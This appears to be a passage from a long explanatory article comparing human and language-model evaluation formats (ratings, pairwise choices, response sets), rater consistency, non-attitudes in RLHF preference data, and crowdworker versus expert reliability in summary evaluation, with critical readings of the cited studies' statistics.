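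Some of this loss comes from recording only the winner. The statistical test that Finch and colleagues used for comparisons does not account for the size of a difference. If differences follow a normal distribution, such a test on 32 pairs has roughly the power of a test on 20 pairs that does account for size. This loss is too small to explain a gap between 6 and 18. For overall quality, however, comparisons and ratings of whole conversations did equally badly, with one significant difference each.

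Finch and colleagues also checked how well each measure predicted the quality judgements of the students who had talked to the chatbots. For the criteria most closely related to quality, ABC-Eval predicted these judgements best and comparisons predicted them worst. Comparisons took 4.4 minutes per conversation, while ratings of whole conversations took 2.8. Finch and colleagues think that ratings of whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality alone.

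Choices were more reliable than ratings in a study of animated characters. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, asked 100 crowdworkers how human-like a character's gestures looked in short videos. Each person used both a 5-point rating and a choice between "left", "right" and "equal". The average of 12 people's judgements had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ratings would need about 25 people to reach 0.77.

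Choices were also faster, at 25 seconds per pair of videos compared with 31 seconds for rating both, possibly because people could play the two videos at the same time only when comparing them. Judging gestures is also very different from judging text, because a viewer can take in two short clips almost at once, whereas someone comparing two 30-message conversations has to remember the first while reading the second.

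### Do both formats pick the same winner?

When systems differ clearly, ratings and choices usually agree. In Steen and Markert's experiment, both formats ranked the same systems first, second and last for coherence. The other two, the human-written summaries and one system, swapped places, but neither format showed a significant difference between them. For repetition, both formats ranked all five in the same order.

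In the gesture study, the two formats agreed almost as well as their reliabilities allowed. Their rank correlation (Kendall's) across videos was 0.46, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66 if the scores follow a normal distribution. With reliabilities of 0.62 and 0.77, noise would limit the ordinary correlation to √(0.62 × 0.77), or 0.69, even if both formats measured exactly the same thing. However, the same people used both formats, so some of the agreement may come from raters remembering and repeating their earlier judgements.

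Scores from the two formats correlated at 0.93 across all of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's words and phrases, but at −0.05 for the 83 positive phrases with a negation. Noise can't fully explain the lower correlation, since the reliabilities for those phrases would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.5. So the formats can diverge on difficult items even when they agree closely overall.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) give the best-known evidence that ratings and choices disagree when people evaluate language models. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, and separately had people compare the same answers in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They then turned each pair of ratings into a preference and checked it against the direct comparison.

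| Result for 500 pairs of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but "equal" in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Each format picked a different winner | 14.2% |

The formats therefore contradicted each other in about 59% of cases, which the paper reports as a serious inconsistency. Its introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but its detailed results give the reverse. Three quarters of these contradictions involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Ratings were likely to tie because about 80% of the scores were 5, 6 or 7. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases.

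That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking one person's choices against the majority of three others. They counted half a point whenever only one side said "equal", and agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives an agreement between ratings and comparisons of 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. Ratings and comparisons therefore disagreed about as much as different people did when making comparisons.

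The two figures are not fully comparable, because majority votes are less noisy than individual choices. Bansal and colleagues also found that the pairs whose ratings and choices contradicted each other were closer in quality, and that people disagreed more about them even within a single format. Much of the inconsistency probably comes from the difficulty of judging two similar answers.

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, found a similar rate of disagreement in conversations with a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. Users had rated their own conversations from 1 to 5, and 44% gave a 5. Experts then compared about 400 pairs of conversations, and disagreed with the users' ratings about roughly a third of them. The disagreement fell as the gap between the ratings grew:

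| Gap between the users' ratings | Experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point gap between users' ratings barely predicted which conversation the experts would prefer. The raters changed along with the format, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the format. Each user had rated a conversation they had just had, perhaps after a good or bad day, while the experts read transcripts of other people's conversations.

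### When the format favours one system

Bansal and colleagues found that disagreement about individual answers may not average out across a whole system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new requests, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, either by comparing them directly or by rating them.

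| Reward model that selected the answers | Gain in win rate when people compared | Gain in win rate when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The gains are relative to unselected answers by Alpaca. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the answers selected with the same format, but the results support this only for comparisons. When people compared answers, the model trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points, which is about twice the standard error if the two win rates are treated as independent. When people rated answers, the model trained on ratings led by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

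A simpler possible explanation is that the reward model trained on comparisons was better, but the ratings were too coarse to show it because so many ended in ties. Researchers could test this by collecting enough ratings to detect a lead of several points. If the ratings still showed no lead, raters would be rewarding different things in the two formats. Meanwhile, a developer who trains a model on choices should be careful about evaluating it only with choices.

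### Preference reversals

The way people express a preference can reverse it. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they name a price, but pay more attention to their chance of winning when they choose. Similarly, a rater might start by counting errors when scoring a summary's accuracy, but go by whatever difference stands out when choosing between two summaries.

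In a 1996 paper, Christopher Hsee, who studies decision-making, described asking people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, showing some people one dictionary and others two. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 and $27. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

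Some qualities of language model answers are also easier to judge in isolation than others. A summary of the library story that leaves out the June deadline can read well on its own, but the omission is obvious next to a summary that mentions it. Separate ratings may therefore favour polished writing, while comparisons make differences in content easier to notice. Comparisons can also draw attention to trivial differences, such as a friendlier opening sentence.

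Most studies of chatbots and summaries can't show which of these effects is at work, because people who rate usually see one output at a time and people who choose see two. The groups therefore differ both in what they see and in the form of their answer. A third group that saw two outputs side by side but scored each one would separate the effects. If its scores agreed with the choices, the difference would come from seeing both outputs, and if they agreed with the separate ratings, it would come from the form of the answer.

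Bansal and colleagues asked some of their annotators to explain their judgements, but the explanations show no consistent pattern. In one case, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them marked the dense answer down heavily. The paper's abstract describes the opposite, with people rating dense answers higher but preferring accuracy when they compared. A systematic reversal should favour the same kind of answer each time. Preference reversals plausibly cause some of the contradictions, but ties and noise may account for most.

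If there are real reversals, neither format is automatically the right one. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. But an omission can harm readers who never notice it, and a rater may need to see a second answer to spot what the first left out.

### Four methods and four models

Popp, Keck and colleagues compared more formats in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (2025). Twenty participants, five for each method, judged eight answers to a single question about why a research institute runs listening tests. The answers came from four language models. Averaged over each model's two answers, the results put the models in this order:

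| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Yes-or-no questions | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
| Comparison of all pairs | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama 2 | Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Luminous |

Popp and colleagues write that Mistral came last under every method, but their own best-worst totals put it second.

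GPT-4's consistent first place depends heavily on how the study selected its texts. It used one of the best and one of the worst of 20 answers from each model. The worst answers from the other three models were useless. Luminous's consisted of the letters A to E, and Mistral's repeated a single phrase. GPT-4's worst answer was fluent and relevant. If only each model's best answer had counted, GPT-4 would have come last under three of the methods and third under the yes-or-no questions. All four methods give gibberish low scores, so their agreement on first place doesn't reveal much about how they differ when the answers are good.

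The changes in order among the other models are no stronger evidence, because four models are too few for a rank correlation to show whether two methods agree. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so only a perfect match, with a probability of 1 in 24, would be significant at the usual 5% level. The orders from ratings and from comparisons of all pairs differ by one swap, which gives a rank correlation of 0.67, but two random orders would match at least that well one time in six. The rank correlation between comparisons of all pairs and best-worst scaling is zero, even though both put GPT-4 first.

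Popp and colleagues consider all four methods valid because their scores for the eight texts correlated at 0.55 to 0.64 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. But the three useless texts came last on that measure and under all four methods. That alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.54, even if the order within the top five and within the bottom three were random.

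Direct rating was the cheapest method. Participants took 26 minutes on average to rate the texts and 61 minutes to compare all 28 pairs, which at €12 an hour comes to about €5 and €12 per person. The difference is plausible because comparing every pair involves much more reading. Three of the five people who compared every pair found it tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Leaving out some pairs would reduce the difference.

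The estimates for a full study are much less certain. Popp and colleagues estimated that comparing the eight texts would cost €69 with ratings and €2,297 with comparisons of all pairs, about 33 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the estimated number of participants, 13 for ratings and 187 for comparisons, which they calculated from the size of the differences they had measured with five people per method.

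The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect. If five people happen to show a difference twice as large as the real one, a study planned from their results will recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs. Errors of that size are quite likely with five people. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to compare the models, but consider it large enough to calculate costs. It is too small for that as well, because the costs depend on the same uncertain differences.

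### Language models as judges

Language models that judge answers also behave differently when they see one answer at a time and when they can compare two. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. The models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on how much it read like the work of a native speaker. When they saw one answer at a time, their grades implied the same result as the human grades (a win, a loss or a tie) for 37% to 45% of the pairs. When they saw both answers together and graded each, this rose to between 50% and 59%.

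The judges never had to pick a winner, so the improvement came from seeing the two answers together. Most studies of people lack this condition. However, the human raters in MENLO had also seen the answers side by side, so the judges may have agreed with them more because both groups worked under the same conditions, not because the judges' grades were more accurate.

Comparison can also make judges more sensitive to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that four language-model judges had rejected, making them more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. In another test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions that the judges had to check, so a tie was correct. The judges gave tied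 scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared them, although they had that option.

Separate scores may resist such tricks partly because they are coarse. A judge that gave every answer the same score would never change its preference, but it would be useless. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it called only 4% of the pairs ties and found real differences between answers it had scored equally.

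Other comparisons reflect no real difference between the answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models as judges. Each model's average scores for two sets of answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, but when the models had to compare the answers, they still picked winners and often picked a different one when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistent verdicts occur mainly when the two answers are close in quality, and that these pairs often matter least for ranking systems. That is much less reassuring when the systems are nearly equal, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

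## Whether the same rater gives the same judgement twice

People, like language-model judges, may answer differently when they judge the same thing again. Test-retest consistency is how often a rater gives the same output the same judgement on two occasions. Without this measure, a disagreement between two raters is hard to interpret, because they may hold different views or either might have answered differently an hour later.

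For scores, a simple comparison separates the two, provided that errors on different occasions are independent:

share of disagreement from lasting differences = 1 − (average squared gap between one rater's two scores) / (average squared gap between two raters' scores)

Suppose that when two raters score the same summary, the squared difference between their scores averages 2. If the squared difference also averages 2 when one rater scores the same summary twice, the disagreement between raters is all noise. If it averages 0.5, three quarters of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters, such as severity or taste.

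The same reasoning works for forced choices. If people repeat their own choice in 80% of pairs, two equally noisy people with identical preferences will also agree in only 80%. If two raters agree in 65%, they probably prefer different outputs in about a quarter of pairs.

Researchers rarely ask raters to judge the same item twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found test-retest results in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Repeat ratings take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that the extra work can make raters careless or tired. The interval between ratings also matters, because raters may remember their first answer after a few minutes and may understand the criterion differently after a few weeks.

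The few repeated judgements available, including the swapped comparisons in *PARIKSHA*, suggest that raters are fairly consistent on some tasks. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labelled the topics of news articles twice, with an alpha of about 0.80 between the two rounds.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two model answers were, from 1 to 5, and later scored some pairs again in reverse order. Every second score was within one point of the first, although alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. These results suggest that raters disagreed with each other but were each fairly consistent, though a one-point margin is generous on a 5-point scale. Two random scores would fall within it 52% of the time if all five scores were equally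 common.

### Answers without opinions

In a 1947 American survey, 70% of respondents gave an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which didn't exist. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, the correlation between their answers was low on several issues. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

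Judgements can also change because people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, as Paul Slovic described in 1995. A rater judging a cautious answer might think first of safety on one day and of helpfulness on another, and so judge it differently. Both judgements reflect something the rater cares about, unlike a non-attitude, which reflects no view of the answer.

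Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses people's judgements to build a reward model. They argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences before deciding how to combine them. They accept that many raters do, particularly when one answer is clearly better, but they are concerned about vague or value-laden questions. Their evidence comes from two public datasets.

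### Identical answers in PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Most held six conversations. A participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded scores from 1 to 100 but hid the numbers from participants. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at every later turn.

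Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly identical material. They report 683 such pairs and count 136 as inconsistent because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. After typing "Hello", one participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Most of the 136 pairs were not exact repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the answers were identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs the person had rated different answers, and may have had good reason to score them differently. Of the 65 pairs with identical answers, 44 also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 by reading them:

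| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as inattention | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

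The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the pairs in the table but less than 4% of all 683 pairs. The table includes only pairs whose scores differed, so its percentages don't describe ratings in general. One person can also supply several pairs. For example, the three scores for the greeting make three pairs, each with a gap of at least 40 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical answers people scored consistently, so we can only estimate how often people contradicted themselves on them. If all 547 consistent pairs had identical answers, the rate of inconsistency would be 65 out of 612, or 11%. If people were no more consistent about identical answers than about different ones, it would be 20%. The true rate probably lies between the two, assuming the count of 683 is right.

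That count is in doubt. A robustness check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, has a larger count of 43,933 pairs and finds 55% of them inconsistent. The rate is still 55% at a required similarity of 1.0. But Ghafouri and colleagues measured the similarity of prompts, and PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four answers to each opening prompt, so there could be up to 48,066 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If such pairs make up most of the 43,933, as its size suggests, the 55% mainly shows that people gave different models different scores, which was their task.

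### Were these two occasions?

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 44 pairs as ratings on different occasions, but PRISM's design makes that doubtful for many of them. At later turns, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side. The model generated them with some randomness, but two short replies could easily be identical. Several of the quoted prompts, such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," are plainly from later turns. A participant is unlikely to have typed that in two conversations and received the same reply from the same model both times.

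Scores of 100 and 50 for identical texts on one screen don't show a change of mind over time. The participant may not have noticed that the texts were the same, or may have used the sliders to pick one. In four of the nine PRISM examples the paper quotes, one of the scores is exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of these participants may not have moved it.

The greeting could have come up in separate conversations, since people can easily start more than one with "Hello". But then it may have appeared beside different answers. People who see several answers at once probably score them partly against each other, so a plain greeting would look better next to a garbled reply than next to a charming one. A proper repeat would keep the other answers and the earlier conversation the same.

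The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and all 18 pairs with generic content were classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but it follows largely from how they defined the categories. A participant might well be certain that the greeting is fine and unsure only whether "fine" belongs in the middle of the slider or at the top.

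### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The second dataset has a cleaner design but no exact repeats. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The raters judged only the requests, not a model's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs with similar wording and judged three of them to be equivalent in meaning:

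| Topic of the pair | Average scores | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

In 16.7% of the comparisons across the three pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

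It is debatable whether the requests are equivalent. One reactor request describes rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the other describes maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could take the first for sabotage and the second for a reckless attempt at efficiency. Raters as a group scored the first request 15 points higher, so they were responding to the wording in a shared way.

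Li and colleagues also deliberately included similar requests with different degrees of harm in the dataset. They had a language model rewrite each original request at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. A pair that looks like a repeat may therefore be two versions meant to differ in harm. This is more likely because the similarity threshold is 0.70, lower than the 0.90 for PRISM.

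The two app requests are better evidence of instability. Their average scores were almost equal, but more than a fifth of raters gave the two very different scores, in directions that roughly cancelled out. But one request rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps, so raters may have disagreed about which detail mattered more.

For the other four pairs, one researcher decided which request was more harmful, and raters clearly reversed that order in 7.9% of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes. Some probably are lapses, such as a score of 100 for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 for a more graphic version. Others could be real opinions. In one pair, the supposedly milder request is for information about objects used for self-injury "to avoid them", which a rater might regard as a pretext.

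### What filtering raters changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average scores by 13.2 points. Both figures and the measure of inconsistency are somewhat misleading.

The measure doesn't involve repeats. It groups requests by theme, such as privacy, and compares the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread for a random set of requests:

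inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for the same rater on random requests

A high inconsistency ratio can mean that a rater notices differences in severity, because PluriHarms deliberately varies the degree of harm. For example, one rater might score three privacy requests, ranging from mild to serious, at 20, 50 and 80, while another scores all three at 80. If both use the scale equally widely elsewhere, the first rater gets the higher ratio but may have been the more careful.

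People with low ratios gave higher harm scores on average (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But people who find nearly everything on a theme harmful have little room to distinguish between requests, which could equally explain the correlation.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, excluding the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of 150 requests (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The published figure of 18.6% appears to be the sum of both comparisons, 28 out of 150.

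The 13.2 points are the difference between the averages of the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some borderline verdicts, and removing the most lenient half would change more. Without a comparison with those two removals, the 17 changes can't be attributed to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

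### Noise or no opinion

Perhaps raters have stable preferences but express them with some error. This is Thurstone's idea again, and economists call such models random-utility models. A person who would pick answer A over B three times out of four has a weak preference for A rather than none. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this describes many constructed preferences, but argue that it doesn't distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes or from reactions to irrelevant wording.

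The size of the gaps gives a rough test of whether they are ordinary noise. Ghafouri and colleagues set the threshold at 15 points because that is about one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. If those shifts were normally distributed around zero, 32% of gaps would exceed 15 points and 5% would exceed 30. In the three equivalent PluriHarms pairs, 29% of gaps exceeded 15 points, but 17% exceeded 30.

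The simplest random-utility model therefore explains how often scores changed noticeably, but not how often they changed a lot. A version where some requests are harder to judge than others, or where raters occasionally lapse, could probably explain both. The data can't show whether the large changes come from lapses, different interpretations or raters having no opinion.

More repeats would help distinguish a weak preference from none. Raters who choose at random will agree with themselves on 50% of repeated pairs, while raters who pick the better answer 75% of the time will agree with themselves on 62.5%. Telling these two kinds of rater apart takes about 120 repeated pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. That is enough to catch someone answering at random when most raters are very consistent, but not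 to detect a weak preference.

The distinction matters less for ranking systems than for learning what an individual wants, because more raters can make up for random choices in a ranking. But repeating questions or adding raters would not remove a reaction to wording that raters share, like the one to the reactor requests.

### When several ratings are right

A rater who gives the greeting a 50 on one day and a 100 on another may have found both scores reasonable on both days. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the item lacks context or the criterion isn't fully defined. For example, a rater can see that a comment would be toxic if meant seriously but harmless as a joke between friends.

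Most rating tasks make the rater pick a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues call any such task forced choice, including a yes-or-no question about one output, which is broader than choosing between outputs. Their alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose 100 raters judge whether a comment is toxic:

| | Half accept only "toxic", half only "not toxic" | All accept both and pick at random |
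|---|---|---|
| Result when each must pick one | 50% "toxic" | About 50% "toxic" |
| Result when each marks all reasonable answers | 50% mark "toxic", 50% mark "not toxic" | 100% mark both |
| Raters who would pick the same answer again | 100% | About 50% |

When each rater gives a single answer, a real dispute over a comment can look the same as agreement that it is ambiguous. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, no number of single answers can recover raters' response sets (all the answers each rater considers reasonable) unless the task has an option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

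Test-retest data would separate the two cases in the table unless raters have a fixed habit for ambiguous comments. A rater who always answers "not toxic" when in doubt will give the same answer both times, so the retest won't reveal the doubt.

Such habits can mislead researchers who check automatic judges against human ratings. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear and 40 are ambiguous, and people answer "not toxic" when in doubt. One automatic judge gets every clear comment right but answers "toxic" when in doubt, so it matches people on 60 comments. Another gets 15 clear comments wrong but also answers "not toxic" when in doubt, so it matches them on 85. A researcher who counts matches will choose the second judge, even though the first differed from people only on ambiguous comments.

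Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They found that validation with single answers could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, Mistral Small came first on a toxicity task by response sets but seventh by single answers, which put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first. The comparison assumes that a judge should reproduce people's response sets. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this lets whoever uses the judge decide how to handle doubtful cases. For example, a platform could remove every comment that might reasonably count as toxic, or only those with no innocent reading.

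Response sets are harder to use on longer scales. A 7-point scale allows 127 sets, or 28 if the marked scores must be consecutive, which is too many to list as separate options. Raters could instead mark the lowest and highest score they would defend, but some would probably mark a wide range to save effort, much as they can press a tie button to avoid reading. Repeating a few items would help here too, because a rater who accepts 5 and 6 the first time and only 2 the second has changed their judgement. If they accept 5 and 6 both times, their judgement is the same, even if a single-score question would have recorded a 5 and then a 6.

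## Crowdworkers and trained raters judging summaries

A rater who gives the same score twice may be wrong both times. Some questions about a summary have better and worse answers, such as whether the article supports a particular claim, and some people answer them more accurately than others. Researchers call such people experts, but the word covers at least four things:

- Subject knowledge lets a rater see that a summary of a medical paper has confused two drugs.
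- Language skill helps a rater notice an ambiguous pronoun.
- Training in the instructions teaches a rater that a repeated word counts against fluency, not against accuracy.
- Motivation, which depends partly on pay, affects whether the rater reads the article at all.

Most studies compare experts with crowdworkers, who do small jobs through an online labour platform and usually have no special training. The two groups tend to differ in several ways at once. They may also want different things from an answer, regardless of how competent they are.

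### Crowdworkers and experts in SummEval

The best-known comparison of crowdworkers and experts comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the dataset that Cong and colleagues later analysed. Both groups followed the same instructions and could see the news article. The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, had at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarisation, so they knew the criteria well but had no special knowledge of the news stories.

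Fabbri and colleagues averaged the crowdworkers' scores and the experts' scores for each summary and found almost no correlation between the two averages. Random error can't explain this. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.71 among the experts, so the averages of five crowdworkers and three experts had reliabilities of roughly 0.83 and 0.88. If both groups had measured the same quality, their averages could have correlated at up to 0.85. The crowdworkers' alpha would have been near zero if they had clicked at random, so they must have agreed on something, but it had little to do with what the experts judged.

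Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show the difference:

| Main fault | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowdworkers | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Repeats the word "camera" three times | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

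The crowdworkers scored the repetitive summary 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than the faultless one on all four criteria. Fabbri and colleagues think the crowdworkers mistook the repetition for a factual error, but lower scores on every criterion look more like a halo effect, which Fabbri and colleagues also suspect in the crowdworkers' ratings generally. A halo effect can't be the whole explanation, though, because crowdworkers who scored only their overall impression should still have tended to prefer the summaries that experts preferred.

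SummEval tested summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019 and used one group of crowdworkers on one platform. Its result shows that crowdworkers can agree moderately with each other and still be a poor substitute for experts, but it doesn't show that this is always the case.

### Accuracy or conformity in the second round

The experts' alpha was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers', and reached 0.71 only after a second. In the second round, Fabbri and colleagues asked an expert to recheck any score more than two points away from another expert's if the other two experts were within a point of each other. For other gaps that large, all three experts rechecked their scores. The experts could see one another's scores as they did this.

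Suppose three experts score a summary's consistency 5, 5 and 2, and the 2 is then changed to a 5. The change makes the average more accurate if the third expert misclicked, but it removes the only correct score if that expert alone noticed that the summary contradicts the article. Alpha rises by the same amount in both cases, and the rise is large because alpha squares the gaps between scores.

Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing other people's scores could pull the experts towards the average, and they encouraged them to remain critical. But the procedure still favoured the majority, since in this example only the third expert has to look again, although the other two may have missed something.

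The second round probably made the ratings of consistency and fluency more accurate, since an expert who rereads the text can find an unsupported claim or a repeated word. It is harder to tell whether it improved the ratings of coherence and relevance, on which the experts still disagreed most afterwards.

Some outside evidence suggests that the final scores reflect real quality. Cong and colleagues found that language models' quality estimates were much closer to the human ratings when those ratings came only from experts. But this doesn't show that the second-round scores were better than the first-round ones. Testing that would require summaries with known errors, or new experts who had not seen anyone's scores.

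### Finding planted errors

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) used known errors to select raters for summaries of science fiction stories. Candidates saw one highlighted clause of a summary at a time and decided whether the story supported it. The researchers had falsified half the clauses, for instance by adding a negation or swapping a name, so guessing would average 50% accuracy.

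| Candidates | Correct answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk | 62% | 0.15 |
| Freelance writers from Upwork, a marketplace for professionals | 90% | 0.71 |

Assuming that raters either knew an answer or guessed, the crowdworkers knew roughly 24% of the answers and the freelancers roughly 80%. The crowdworkers held Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification and had approval rates above 90%, so these credentials were little help in finding raters who knew the answers.

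The test can't show whether professional writing experience made the difference, because the freelancers had also been through an interview and were competing for further work at $15 to $16.50 an hour. The 90% figure may also overstate how well the freelancers did, since it may cover only the six whom Krishna and colleagues hired for scoring at least 85%, not all nine who took the test.

Because each clause has a right answer, low agreement is a clear warning in this task.

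Even good raters agree less on some material. In the main study, kappa was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for biomedical papers, although the three people who judged the papers came from the same group of six and had experience with such articles. Part of the drop comes from how often raters used each label, because a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50% fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. The rest of the drop may reflect harder texts or gaps in subject knowledge.

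### Crowdworkers checking hotel summaries

Crowdworkers in a more recent study did badly on a task that seems easier. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. Each person marked any unsupported words in eight texts and completed two attention checks. One check paired a description of a hotel in Dubai with a promotional text that promised views across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

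Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, even though passing raised their pay from £8 to £12.60 an hour. Many workers marked too many errors. Specialists at the travel company trivago examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors.

The problem was worse with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked any statement they couldn't quickly find in the description. But two workers' marks overlapped more for longer descriptions (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for shorter ones (0.28), possibly because both workers marked the statements that were hardest to find. The difference is small, but it shows how agreement could rise while accuracy falls.

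Crowdworkers had done better on an earlier, simpler version of the task, in which they only had to say whether a text contained an error and of which kind. About two thirds of those judgements came from people who had passed the single attention check. At that rate, about 45% would pass two independent checks, nearly twice the share in the harder task.

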